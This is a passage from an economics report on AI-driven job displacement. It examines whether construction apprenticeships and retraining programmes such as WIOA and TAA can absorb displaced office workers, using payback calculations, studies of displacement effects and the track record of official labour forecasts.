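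| 2007 | 192,128 | 52,109 | 451,056 |
| 2008 | 112,582 | 35,015 | 432,323 |
| 2009 | 87,057 | 47,054 | 408,383 |
| 2010 | 79,666 | 46,294 | 376,789 |
| 2011 | 93,560 | 49,993 | 336,265 |
| 2012 | 104,332 | 53,083 | 285,041 |

New apprentice registrations fell by 59% in three years. Completions held up much better, apart from a dip in 2008, because people who had started during the boom were still finishing. Jobs were scarce when they qualified. In 2011 there was one job opening for every 16 unemployed construction workers, according to a newspaper report cited in *The Great Regression's Impact on Construction Training Programs* (Gaal, 2013).

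The small classes of 2009 and 2010 were due to finish around 2013 to 2015, when building was recovering. ConstructConnect's *Using Technology to Turn the Tide on Construction Productivity* gives average completions of 44,643 a year over about the five years to 2015. If that count is comparable with the table, only about 40,000 people a year finished from 2013 to 2015, a quarter fewer than in 2012. So the trades produced more qualified people in the slump than in the recovery. The timing was as bad as in a cobweb cycle, but the cause was different. The crash came from housing and finance, and apprentices were too small a part of the workforce to have caused it. Employers' cuts to apprenticeships made the later shortage worse.

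Construction apprenticeship starts also fell in England, from 22,400 in 2010/11 to 13,700 two years later, according to Construction Management. In Canada, according to Home Builder Canada, new apprenticeship registrations in all trades fell from 93,400 in 2014 to 72,000 in 2016, with the steepest drop in oil-producing Alberta, while the industry was still warning of a dire shortage of skilled workers.

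In Switzerland, by contrast, Lüthi and Wolter (2020) found in *Are apprenticeships business cycle proof?* that an economic shock reduces new apprenticeships only slightly, and that firms make up the loss within a year. One likely reason is that most Swiss firms recover the cost of training before the apprenticeship ends, according to a study cited by Brunello, so they can afford to train apprentices they may not need afterwards. An American contractor who relies on the later years to recover the cost has more to lose if work runs out.

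### Starting and finishing

Most people who start an American building apprenticeship don't finish it, even in good times. In *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States*, Srikanth, Baker and colleagues (2024) followed 335,212 apprentices who started between January 2013 and June 2023. By the end, 24.8% had completed, 40.1% had cancelled and 35.0% were still training, so 38% of the apprenticeships that had ended were completed. The eventual completion rate is probably somewhat higher, because people tend to leave early (about a fifth left in the first year) and those still training had already passed the period of highest risk.

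Roofing apprentices had the highest cancellation rate, at 58.5%, while electrical apprentices were less likely to leave than those in most other trades. Cancellation also rose with age, a concern for mid-career workers entering the trades. But once the researchers adjusted for trade, region and other differences, the odds of cancelling were only 7% higher for apprentices over 55 than for those under 25.

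Apprentices who start at the top of a boom seem less likely to finish. Helmer and Altstadt (2013), in *Apprenticeship*, studied completion in the building trades for the Aspen Institute, a research organisation. According to ConstructConnect's summary, 36% of apprenticeships begun in 2006 and 2007 had been completed by May 2012 and 46% had been cancelled. In Bilginsoy's earlier sample of 12,715 apprentices who began in 1989, 47% completed and 39% cancelled within about six years. The samples cover different trades and states, so the bust may explain only part of the difference.

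Downturns also lengthen the training lag. Bilginsoy found that when the unemployment rate in construction was five percentage points higher, both completions and cancellations were about five points lower by the end of the fifth year. Apprentices had fewer better-paid jobs to leave for and less work to build up their hours. An apprentice who gets 1,500 hours a year instead of 2,000 needs five years and four months to reach 8,000 hours, rather than four years.

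Apprentices may be unable to wait out a deep slump. Gaal, who ran training for the carpenters' union in St. Louis, reported that its joint programme lost more than 1,400 apprentices between 2001 and 2011, mainly because they lacked work. The programme had spent about $5.4 million on them, or nearly $3,900 each.

In Bilginsoy's sample, 58% of apprentices in joint programmes completed their training, compared with 30% in programmes that employers ran alone. Joint programmes can move an apprentice to another contractor when the first runs out of work, and *Registered Apprenticeship in Construction Built to Last* (2022) stresses this advantage in an industry of small firms and intermittent jobs. Union apprentices may also be more willing to stay because they earn higher wages afterwards. An office worker who takes the first place on offer from a single small firm is more exposed to a downturn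 than one who joins a joint programme.

### What is driving demand in 2026

Demand for the trades in 2026 comes from three sources that could move in different directions: replacing workers who leave, housing, and data centres. Replacement is the steadiest and accounts for most of electricians' openings. Housing is weaker. The National Association of Home Builders' *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026) reports that construction job openings fell in August, while data centre construction was up 46% from a year earlier.

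Data centres are the third source and, for now, the strongest. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs since 2022 relative to the broader trend in construction, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). These figures measure growth above a trend, not the number of people working on data centre sites. The work ends when the building is finished.

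Much of the rest of construction is flat or shrinking. In *Data centers dominate construction's latest economic reports*, Obando (2026) found that nearly every measure showed strength in AI projects and weakness in other private building. Only half of American metropolitan areas added construction jobs over the year, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). Atlanta lost the most jobs. An apprentice's prospects therefore depend heavily on where she lives.

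Data centre building might slow before apprentices who start now qualify. Goldman projects $125 billion of American data centre construction in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs CEO Says AI Investment Demand Held Firm Amid Market Swings* (2026). But someone who starts a five-year apprenticeship in late 2026 will finish in late 2031. Local opposition adds to the risk. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count, reported in Political Wire. Developers can move a project to another state more easily than an apprentice with a family can follow it.

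Suppose a quarter of Goldman's 319,000 jobs, about 80,000, belong to electricians. That is 10% of the occupation. If a slowdown eliminated them all within a year or two and nothing replaced them, contractors would cut their intake of apprentices by far more than 10%. First-year apprentices would be the most likely to leave, and those near the end of their training would qualify into a crowded trade.

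The damage would probably be smaller than in 2008, because housing is already weak and has less room to fall. Electricians can also move from data centres to houses, hospitals or the power grid, whereas many petroleum engineers had little use for their training outside oil. Apprentices who had nearly finished would have a few bad years but would not lose their trade.

### How many office workers the trades could take

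The trades that office workers hear most about are electrical work, plumbing, and heating and cooling. Together they have roughly 157,000 openings a year: 72,700 for electricians and, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024–34 projections, about 44,000 for plumbers and pipefitters and 40,000 for heating and cooling technicians.

The next table assumes that some of Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million most vulnerable workers, or of the 37.1 million in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, start training in these three trades at a steady rate over ten years, that customers want no more trade work than before, and that sponsors find places for everyone. The fall in pay comes from the model used earlier for a lasting rise in entry:

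long-run fall in pay = *b* × (extra entrants ÷ usual entrants) / (1 + *e* × *b*)

The entry response *e* is between 2 and 3 and the wage response *b* is between 0.5 and 1, as in Freeman's estimates. The usual number of entrants equals the number of yearly openings.

| Who starts training over ten years | Starters a year | Share of yearly openings | Fall in pay if all qualify | Fall in pay if 38% qualify |
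|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the 6.1 million | 12,200 | 8% | 2–3% | about 1% |
| 5% of the 6.1 million | 30,500 | 19% | 4–6% | about 2% |
| 10% of the 6.1 million | 61,000 | 39% | 8–13% | 3–5% |
| 5% of the 37.1 million | 185,500 | 118% | 24–39% | 9–15% |

The trades could take in a few per cent of the most vulnerable group with little loss of pay, but taking in even one in twenty of all highly exposed workers would bring a large loss. The last column is calculated as if everyone who drops out leaves the trade altogether, though some would stay as helpers and still compete for work.

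Training places may run out first. *Reaching the Goal of One Million Apprenticeships*, by the workforce organisation JFF, reports more than 300,000 new registrations a year across all occupations and finds that growth is levelling off. If 5% of the 6.1 million applied in a single year, they would need about as many places as the whole system offers. Trade school enrolment is rising, but students still need an employer because they get most of their training hours on the job.

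An association of builders estimates that the construction industry will need 349,000 additional workers in 2026, according to the trade magazine Contractor. Registered programmes meet only a small part of that need. Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* estimates that 38,000 to 43,000 people completed a construction apprenticeship in fiscal year 2025. If all of them had joined the three trades, they would have filled about a quarter of the openings in those trades.

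The median electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, only about 1.3% more than a year earlier. That was less than half the rise for all workers, and if contractors everywhere were badly short of electricians, their pay should have risen faster than other people's. But a growing number of low-paid apprentices can hold down the median, and a national figure can hide steep rises in places like Baton Rouge, where construction is growing quickly. The figures also predate much of the data centre hiring of 2026. Most likely, the shortage is real in some places and specialties, and contractors elsewhere would like more workers at the present wage.

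Kiplinger's *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis* argues against relying on the trades. Jennifer Schwab Wangers, who wrote it, has an interest in the subject as president of a company that sells training products. She notes that a new heating technician earns $20 to $25 an hour in many areas, or about $42,000 to $52,000 for a full year. That would be a severe cut for a manager with a six-figure salary and a large mortgage. A secretary might take no cut at all, so the pay objection is weakest for the group that has the most trouble adapting to a job loss. Those workers face other obstacles, including physical strain and early starts that clash with school runs.

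The argument also depends on career changers arriving at the same time. The trades can accept many of them over a decade, particularly if schools send fewer young people. The trades would struggle if layoffs sent the same number to contractors in one year, and would struggle more if the layoffs coincided with a recession, because contractors would be cutting apprenticeship places.

### How long manual work stays a shelter

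Robots are already good at some manual work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

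Rewiring an old house is harder than either test. The robot on the production line handled known parts in a fixed place, while an electrician may open a wall and find something that isn't on any drawing. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time would complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 44% of the time. A robot that detects and corrects its mistakes would do better, but a bad connection sealed behind plaster can start a fire months later.

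These results, however, are a poor basis for expecting the trades to be safe from automation for forty years. An apprentice who starts at 22 will still be working in the 2060s. Language models not designed to control robots can already complete more than half of a set of simulated tasks, and both the models and the machines are improving quickly. Cost, licensing rules and manufacturing time will probably slow the spread of robots once they are capable, but nobody can say by how many years.

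Robots are best suited to new buildings with hundreds of identical rooms or server racks, and contractors can move much of that work into factories, where robots are easier to use. Repairs in old, cramped and occupied buildings are likely to be automated last. The data centre sites now drawing people into the trades may therefore be among the first to need fewer workers, so an apprentice who learns only that kind of work would be taking a larger risk than one who also learns repairs. AI could affect pay sooner than robots do, if a headset or phone can guide a less trained person through work that used to need an electrician.

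Moving to a trade can be worthwhile even if its shelter from AI doesn't last a whole career. Suppose the secretary could otherwise earn the American median of $50,980. If she averages 70% of the median electrician's pay during a four-year apprenticeship, she earns about $44,200 a year and gives up roughly $27,000 in total. Once qualified, she earns about $12,200 a year more than in her office job and recovers the loss in a little over two years. If she starts in 2027, she breaks even around 2033, provided that she finishes on time and crowding doesn't cut her pay. If she would have lost her office job to AI in 2028, she comes out ahead much sooner, because she gives up less income by leaving.

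## What retraining does for displaced workers

The secretary in the last example recovers her losses quickly because apprentice electricians earn a wage while they train. Most other courses pay no wage. A displaced worker who enrols in one gives up the wages she could have earned in the meantime, and how long she takes to recover them depends on the length of the course and her pay afterwards.

Suppose a displaced worker can take a job at $38,000 now, or train unpaid for two years, with fees of $5,000 a year, and then earn $55,000. Training costs her $86,000 in fees and lost wages. She then earns $17,000 a year more than she otherwise would, so she recovers the cost about five years after qualifying. If crowding in the new occupation cuts its wage by 15%, to $46,750, her yearly gain falls by almost half, to $8,750, because the gain is only the difference between the two wages. Recovering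 the cost then takes nearly ten years.

| | Two years | Two years, pay 15% lower | Four years | Four years, pay 15% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $86,000 | $86,000 | $172,000 | $172,000 |
| Extra pay per year | $17,000 | $8,750 | $17,000 | $8,750 |
| Years to recover the cost after qualifying | 5.1 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 19.7 |
| Age at recovery, starting at 30 | 37 | 42 | 44 | 54 |
| Age at recovery, starting at 50 | 57 | 62 | 64 | 74 |
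| Age at recovery, starting at 58 | 65 | 70 | 72 | 82 |

A worker who starts retraining at 30 gains financially in every case, though in the worst case she doesn't break even until she is 54. At 50, a two-year course pays off even if crowding lowers the wage. A four-year course leaves her $49,000 better off by age 67 if the wage holds steady and $58,000 worse off if it falls. At 58, she gains only from a two-year course at the full wage, which leaves her $33,000 better off by 67. She might do better with *wage insurance*, a temporary top-up for people who take a lower-paid job.

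These sums leave out interest. If she had to borrow the $43,000 a year at 5%, a two-year course would take about six years to pay back instead of five, or 14 instead of ten with crowding. After a four-year course at the lower wage, her extra pay wouldn't cover the interest. The sums also assume that she finishes. If she drops out after a year, she will have lost $43,000 and probably gained little.

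The return on retraining depends as much on the job a worker gives up as on the one she trains for. If AI has reduced clerical pay and her best offer is $30,000 a year, a two-year course costs her $70,000 in fees and lost pay, raises her earnings by $25,000 a year, and pays back in under three years. If nobody will hire her, the course costs only the fees. Retraining therefore looks best for workers whose old skills have lost most of their value, provided they can find work in the new occupation.

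### Measured gains for workers from exposed occupations

Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the US government pays for courses and helps people look for work. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, assembled records of 1.9 million periods of WIOA training between 2012 and 2024 and compared trainees' earnings with those of similar people who received only job-search help. Before 2020, trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about $900 a quarter relative to the comparison group. In 2022–2024, the gain was about $2,900. Trainees from less exposed occupations had large gains throughout.

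The comparison group matters because people tend to enter training after their earnings have dropped. Someone who normally earns $10,000 a quarter might be earning $6,000 when she signs up, and might have climbed back to $9,000 without any course. A before-and-after comparison would count that recovery as an effect of the training. Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee to a person from an occupation with similar AI exposure in the same year, taking earlier earnings into account. Caseworkers decide who may enter training, so the choice isn't entirely the worker's. But trainees weren't chosen at random, and they may be more determined or have better prospects in ways the records don't show.

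If the programme paid the fees for a one-year course and a worker gave up a $38,000 job to attend, a gain of $2,900 a quarter, or $11,600 a year, would make up her lost wages in a little over three years. At $900 a quarter, it would take more than ten. If the gains are in 2010 dollars, as they were in the first version of the paper, they are worth more in today's money and both periods would be shorter.

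That first version, from August 2025, also shows that the estimate could use few of the records. Local agencies choose whether to report occupation codes, and the matched sample contained only 108,215 periods of training. It included only people with earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three after it, so the result leaves out trainees who failed to find work, as well as any losses or gains after the first nine months.

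The economists also asked whether exposed workers should learn to work with AI or move away from it. In the first version of their paper, trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than exposed workers who pursued more general skills. In the latest version, the economists attribute the rise in gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and less to courses in skills that complement AI. This is encouraging for an individual, but it means that the best-paying route out of exposed work is into shelter occupations, where other trainees are also heading.

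It is unclear why the gains tripled. The first version credited the tight labour market, in which employers had to consider people they would normally reject and a certificate helped an applicant stand out. That can't be the whole explanation, because unemployment was also low in 2019. But if it is an important part, the recent figures come from a favourable period, and people who retrain after mass layoffs would probably gain less.

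### A less favourable view of the same programme

Jacobs and Canedy (2026) examined about 23 million records from the US Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) programme in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They found that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Among participants with usable data, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation.

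Most of these people received no training. Only about 4.5% of the records involve a course, and the rest mostly involve job matching or careers advice. It isn't surprising that someone who gets help with a job search finds a job like the last one. The trainees Hyman and colleagues studied are a small minority in this data, and the comparison group comes from the majority.

Hyman and colleagues measured earnings and exposure to AI, while Jacobs and Canedy built an index from −1 to 1 that gives equal weight to changes in pay and changes in how routine the work is, meaning how much of it consists of repetitive tasks that follow set rules. They chose routine work because ordinary computers, more than AI, were automating jobs in the years they studied. A worker's new job can be just as routine but less exposed to AI, or less routine but more exposed.

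Among trainees, 39% moved to a job with fewer routine mental tasks, compared with 22% of people who had no training. This is a large proportional difference, although Jacobs and Canedy call it a slight increase. More than three-quarters of trainees also earned more afterwards. They had started from very low pay, roughly half that of other participants, so part of the rise was probably recovery from a bad period.

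The trends over time also seem to conflict. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of participants with a positive score fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, while the gains of Hyman and colleagues' trainees grew. But those gains are measured against people who got only job-search help. If that group was doing worse by 2023, the gains would grow even if trainees did no better than before.

Jacobs and Canedy matched 64,527 trainees to similar people without training and found that the trainees scored 0.009 lower on the index, which is practically no difference. Half of the index is pay, so a large earnings gain should have shown up. But the match was imperfect, because suitable comparison people were scarce and 40,008 of the matches reused someone already in the sample. The index for individual occupations also rests on only about 230,000 of the 23 million records. Hyman and colleagues measured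 pay directly, so their estimate of $2,900 a quarter is probably the better guide to what trainees earned in the first months, but the conflict between the two studies is a reason not to treat it as settled.

Displaced workers may gain less than the average trainee. In the first version of Hyman and colleagues' paper, over half of the WIOA trainees came through the stream for low-income adults and about a third through the stream for dislocated workers, who had been laid off. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 66% of participants in the low-income stream had a positive score, compared with 49% in the dislocated worker stream. People who have lost a good job have more earnings to recover. Success also declined with age, from 65% of those in their early twenties to 53% at ages 50 to 54 and 47% at 60 to 64. These shares leave out people who found no work, so they probably overstate success most for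 the older groups.

Apprenticeships did better than other kinds of training. About 71% of apprentices had a positive score. In a matched comparison of 1,483 pairs, apprentices scored 0.038 higher than similar people who had not been apprentices. Apprentices were 28 on average, compared with 37 for other participants, and more of them already had jobs when they entered the programme. Employers also choose their apprentices and have work for them, so part of the advantage comes from being selected for a place. Apprenticeships made up only about 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24.

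### Workers displaced by trade

Better evidence on cause and effect comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for Americans whose jobs had gone to imports or moved abroad. It paid for longer training and extended unemployment benefits during that training. Some of the government investigators who reviewed applications approved far more than others. Two groups of workers laid off from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting help simply because different investigators reviewed their applications.

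Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used this chance assignment to study about 300,000 workers over 20 years. This earlier study by the same economist has a much stronger design, because an investigator's leniency is unrelated to a worker's ability or determination. The workers he inferred had taken up the help lost about $10,000 in income while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained.

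About a third of this gain came from higher wages and the rest from being employed more. The yearly gain shrank, and by the tenth year the two groups were earning the same. In the payback example, the extra $17,000 a year continues until retirement. If it instead shrank steadily to nothing over ten years, the worker would receive about $94,000 in total, only slightly more than the $86,000 cost of a two-year course.

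Hyman thinks the benefit of retraining faded because the new skills went out of date. It faded only in states where training was short, and 62% of the courses led to vocational qualifications that take less time than typical college degrees. A short course costs less and leaves less time for the job market to change before the worker qualifies, but its benefit may not last. A long course may have a more lasting benefit, but its cost is harder for an older worker to recoup.

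The government spent an average of $10,000 a year per worker on training and $15,000 on benefits, or about $50,000 for a worker who took both for two years. Hyman estimated the yearly return at between 0% and 9.1%, counting this spending and the wages that trainees gave up. He considers that a lower estimate, partly because some eligible workers never used the help, which pulls down the measured gain.

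In counties with above-median unemployment, the programme also made the workers it helped about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and about 50 points more likely to change industry. These effects are far larger than those in the WIOA records. This may be because many of these workers had lost jobs in factories with no local equivalent, so they couldn't return to the same field. Clerks who lose jobs to AI may be in the same position if every local employer buys the same software.

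*Further Education During Unemployment* (Leung and Pei, 2023) compared unemployed people who enrolled in college with others who had similar earnings histories. Those who enrolled earned less while they studied and persistently more afterwards, mostly because more of them had jobs. The paper also lists evaluations of federal training for dislocated workers that found effects ranging from zero to negative and long-lasting. The research suggests that retraining can help displaced workers, but that the benefit depends on the course, the worker and when they finish.

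TAA never reached most people harmed by imports. Hyman cites evidence that they turned mainly to disability insurance. The programme has since been winding down. According to the United Steelworkers' *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), only 3,110 people were still receiving help at the end of September 2023.

### Qualifying into a weak market

An official evaluation of the same trade programme, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), was much less encouraging. It compared participants with similar people who claimed only unemployment insurance, and found little benefit. Hyman points to the timing. The workers had lost manufacturing jobs in 2005 and 2006 and trained for up to two or three years, so many finished during or just before the recession that began in December 2007. The comparison group had looked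 for work earlier, while employers were still hiring. The study followed both groups for four years, which was too short to see whether the trainees caught up.

Any long course carries this risk. The trainees would have finished at a bad moment even if nobody else had chosen the same occupation. By contrast, a worker who enrols in the middle of a slump gives up little by studying and may qualify during a recovery.

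Workers who finish retraining when jobs are scarce may earn less long after they find work. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Kahn (2010) and by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2012), which found that people who graduated during recessions earned less for years afterwards. That research covers new graduates, and displaced workers may fare differently because they might have more contacts and experience but also have less time to catch up.

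In the payback example, suppose the worker qualifies in a slump and starts on 10% less than the normal $55,000, and this loss shrinks to nothing in equal steps over ten years. She gives up about $30,000 in all and needs about six and a half years to recover her costs instead of five. If she also spends a year without work before finding that job, she needs nearly nine years of pay to break even. She would still recover her costs before retiring if she were 50, but not if she were 58.

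Taking any available job has long-term costs too. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Neffke and colleagues in which displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years to what they would have earned without losing their jobs. Those who moved to less demanding jobs never caught up. People who can move up probably differ from those who cannot, so the study doesn't prove that a course would close the gap, but it suggests that a worker who takes the $38,000 job shouldn't count on recovering their former earnings.

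### From a few trainees to many

Most of this evidence comes from programmes that train few people. WIOA gives training vouchers to about 200,000 people a year, at a cost of about $500 million, or $2,500 each. At that rate, it would take thirty years to train the 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider most vulnerable. If governments trained them much faster, the results might be quite different from those measured so far.

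In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the people who received training had a median age of 30, and most had low incomes. Many had worked in customer service, shops or warehouses. An expanded programme for office workers would include more people in their fifties, whose results have been worse, and more people who would need a well-paid job to match their previous salary.

Trainees would also head for the same occupations. Heavy truck driving was the most common occupation among WIOA trainees after training, at 16.1%. Registered nurses, practical nurses and medical assistants accounted for another 13.1%. Jacobs and Canedy also cite an estimate by David Deming that about 40% of participants end up in low-paid support roles such as nursing assistant. Thousands of people can enter these occupations each year without much effect on pay. If ten times as many did, employers would have less need to raise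 wages to attract them, and each trainee would gain less.

Truck driving also shows that it can be hard to tell which occupations are safe from AI. In 2016 the US president's economic advisers expected 1.3 million drivers to face competition from self-driving vehicles within ten years, according to Hyman. Yet publicly funded training sent more people into truck driving than into any other occupation.

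A trainee can also take a job that someone else would have got. Suppose 150 people in a town compete for 100 jobs, so that each has a 67% chance. A programme helps 50 of them present themselves better, and 40 of these find work. The other 100 compete for the remaining 60 jobs. The programme has raised the helped group's chances by 13 percentage points, to 80%, and lowered everyone else's by seven, to 60%, but the town has no more people in work than before. An economist who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the programme raises employment by 20 points.

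Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested for this in France, where a programme helped young, educated job seekers find work. They randomly set the share of eligible people offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all, then randomly chose the individuals within each market. They could then compare people who weren't offered help in markets where the programme operated with people in markets where it didn't. In the invented town, that comparison would show the fall from 67% to 60%.

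After eight months, job seekers assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those not assigned. But the advantage didn't last, and part of it came at the expense of eligible job seekers who had received no help. These losses were greater where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers, and where the labour market was weak. The economists concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

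The French programme helped people search for jobs but did not teach them a new occupation. Training should displace fewer people when it fills shortages. If a hospital has nursing vacancies it cannot fill, a clerk who becomes a nurse takes nobody else's job and leaves one fewer applicant for clerical work. When jobs in the new occupation are scarce, as they were for Californian nursing graduates in 2011, she competes with other new graduates, and the effect of training is probably much closer to that of the French programme.

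Much of the measured gain from retraining comes from being in work more often, including two-thirds of the gain in Hyman's trade study and most of the gain that Leung and Pei measured. This matters because a higher wage can reflect more valuable work, but a better chance of getting a job may partly come at the expense of other job seekers. Neither study was designed to measure those losses. Hyman and colleagues' gains for AI-exposed workers concern pay alone, because they kept only people with jobs, but their comparison group consists of other job seekers whom trainees may have beaten to a better position.

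Displacement, in which trained people take jobs that others would have got, might also explain a long-running disagreement about when training works best. The first version of Hyman and colleagues' study found that training had higher returns in tight labour markets, whereas a review of more than 200 evaluations by Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) suggested that programmes work better in weak ones. If displacement is greater when jobs are scarce, comparing trained and untrained people will show a large gap in a slump even when total employment has hardly changed. Evaluations of retraining during a wave of AI layoffs could then look encouraging even if it added few jobs.

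Manning and Aguirre raise a similar problem for their own estimates, which come from people who lost jobs while the rest of the economy continued as normal. The estimates could be misleading if, for example, many clerical workers moved into child care at the same time.

### Workers who cannot wait

Displaced workers with savings can choose a longer course or wait for a place at a nursing school, while those without savings have to take what is available. Office clerks, general secretaries and medical secretaries account for about five million of the 6.1 million workers Manning and Aguirre class as most vulnerable.

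The table shows the largest occupations in this group and, for comparison, two other highly exposed ones. A score of 14 for ability to adapt means the occupation's average worker is better placed to adapt than only 14% of American workers.

| Occupation | Workers | Exposure score | Ability to adapt (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks, general | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants, general | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
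| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 53% | 24 |
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 58% | 11 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 157,000 | 50% | 15 |
| *Financial and investment analysts* | 341,000 | 50% | 99 |
| *Web developers* | 79,000 | 64% | 97 |

The score counts a household's savings as the money it can reach quickly, minus unsecured debts. It excludes the household's home, business and car. A worker with living costs of $30,000 a year would need $70,000 to complete a two-year course at $5,000 a year, and $140,000 for a four-year course. A partner's wage, a grant or a part-time job would reduce this, but many clerical workers could not come close to covering it. Manning and Aguirre cite evidence that when someone in a Danish household lost a job, the household cut its spending by only about 30% of the lost income. A household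 that did the same after losing a $38,000 wage would have to find nearly $27,000 a year from savings, benefits or other earnings.

Older workers who can afford the course may still struggle to find work once they qualify. Manning and Aguirre cite a study of mass layoffs in which workers aged 51 to 65 were still less likely to be employed four years later, while those under 50 had lost almost nothing. The study attributed the difference to younger workers' greater willingness to move.

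Where a worker lives also affects how long she has to wait. The most vulnerable occupations account for 3.9% of workers in American towns and cities on average, but as much as 6.9% in some college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, are among those with high shares. A university secretary who is laid off in such a town can probably retrain at a nearby college, but she may find few employers when she finishes, and several former colleagues may be applying to them too.

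Workers who still have their jobs can keep their current wage while they train, which displaced workers cannot. The clerk who earns $38,000 could take the two-year course in the evenings over four years, for the same $10,000 in fees. She would reach the $55,000 job two years later than if she had quit to study full time, but by the end of the fourth year she would have earned $42,000 more. Even if her employer abolished her post after two years and she finished the course full time, she would still be $21,000 ahead. Some courses cannot be taken entirely in the evenings, since hospital placements often take place during the day, and some workers, such as parents of young children, may have no free evenings.

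## Steering people between occupations: forecasts, enrolment data and quotas

Governments try to steer students and career changers by forecasting how many workers an occupation will need, publishing data on pay and enrolment, and, in some professions, capping training places. Any of these might prevent a rush into shelter occupations, but a forecast that overestimates demand can start one, and a cap set too low can cause a shortage.

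### Forecasts that change what people choose

Publishing a forecast of a shortage of electricians can change the number of electricians. Suppose officials expect an occupation to be 10,000 workers short in 2031 if enrolment stays as it is, and every 1,000 workers of published shortage attracts 1,500 more people into training. If they publish their forecast, another 15,000 people train and the occupation ends up with 5,000 too many workers, even though the forecast was correct when they made it.

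They could allow for the reaction by publishing a smaller number:

published shortage = shortage if nobody reacts ÷ (1 + *r*)

Here *r* is the number of extra trainees for each worker in the published shortage. In the example *r* is 1.5, so the officials would publish a shortage of 4,000. That figure attracts 6,000 people, which leaves a shortage of 4,000, as forecast. But *r* is very hard to know in advance, because it depends on how many people hear the forecast, believe it and can find a training place. Newspapers may also describe a shortage of 4,000 in much the same words as one of 10,000.

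A forecast of a shortage can be useful even if people's response to it prevents the shortage. If *r* were 1, the extra trainees would fill the gap exactly, and anyone who checked the forecast in 2031 would wrongly conclude that it had been useless. An employment projection can look accurate and still mislead people. If an optimistic projection draws more people into a trade, pay falls, contractors hire more workers at the lower pay, and employment grows as projected, but the people who relied on the projection earn less than they expected.

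### The record of official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares the agency's projections for 2014 to 2024 with what happened. The projections were right 86% of the time about whether a group of occupations would grow or shrink, up from 77% in the BLS evaluation for 2012 to 2022. That is equivalent to 19 of the 22 major groups, but only four groups shrank, so predicting growth for all 22 would have been right for 18. Employment grew by 12.9% on average, about twice the projected 6.5%, partly because of the recoveries after the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic.

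BLS also compared its projections with a simple rule that every occupation keeps its present share of all jobs. Across 820 detailed occupations, BLS's total error was about 7% smaller than the rule's, but the rule was more accurate for 345 of them. For health professionals, a group that includes nurses, BLS's error was 0.04 percentage points of all employment and the rule's was 0.55. BLS was also more accurate for construction. For health support workers, such as nursing assistants, BLS was much less accurate, with an error of 0.46 points against the rule's 0.02.

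*The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), written by the official then in charge of them, found that the Bureau had projected broad trends fairly accurately but that its accuracy had not improved over time. The projections are a reasonable guide to whether a large field will grow but a poor way to choose between two occupations, and they leave out how many other people are training. Outside forecasters can also do badly. According to ASEE Prism, a 2013 National Research Council study described job prospects in energy and mining as bright, a year before the oil price fell and petroleum engineers' jobs began to disappear.

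### The missing shortage of scientists

In 1984 the White House asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, to analyse the supply of scientists and engineers. The resulting study, published in 1987, projected a "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees between 1985 and 2010, according to *Review Process for the National Science Foundation's Science and Engineering Pipeline Study* (Wells, 1992). By shortfall the NSF meant the gap between the number of degrees and a past or expected level, but many readers took it to mean the number of unfilled jobs.

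Wells, an official of the government's audit office, found that of nine people the NSF named as reviewers of the study, eight had given no formal comments and the ninth couldn't remember. The NSF had meanwhile distributed the results on eight further occasions. West (1992) reported in *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* that a panel of experts told a House subcommittee in April 1992 that the shortage had never appeared and that many fields had a surplus. They objected that the study had used the peak supply of 1984 to 1986 as a guide to future demand. Peter House, who had carried out the study, answered that he had described a hypothetical situation and never meant to forecast the job market.

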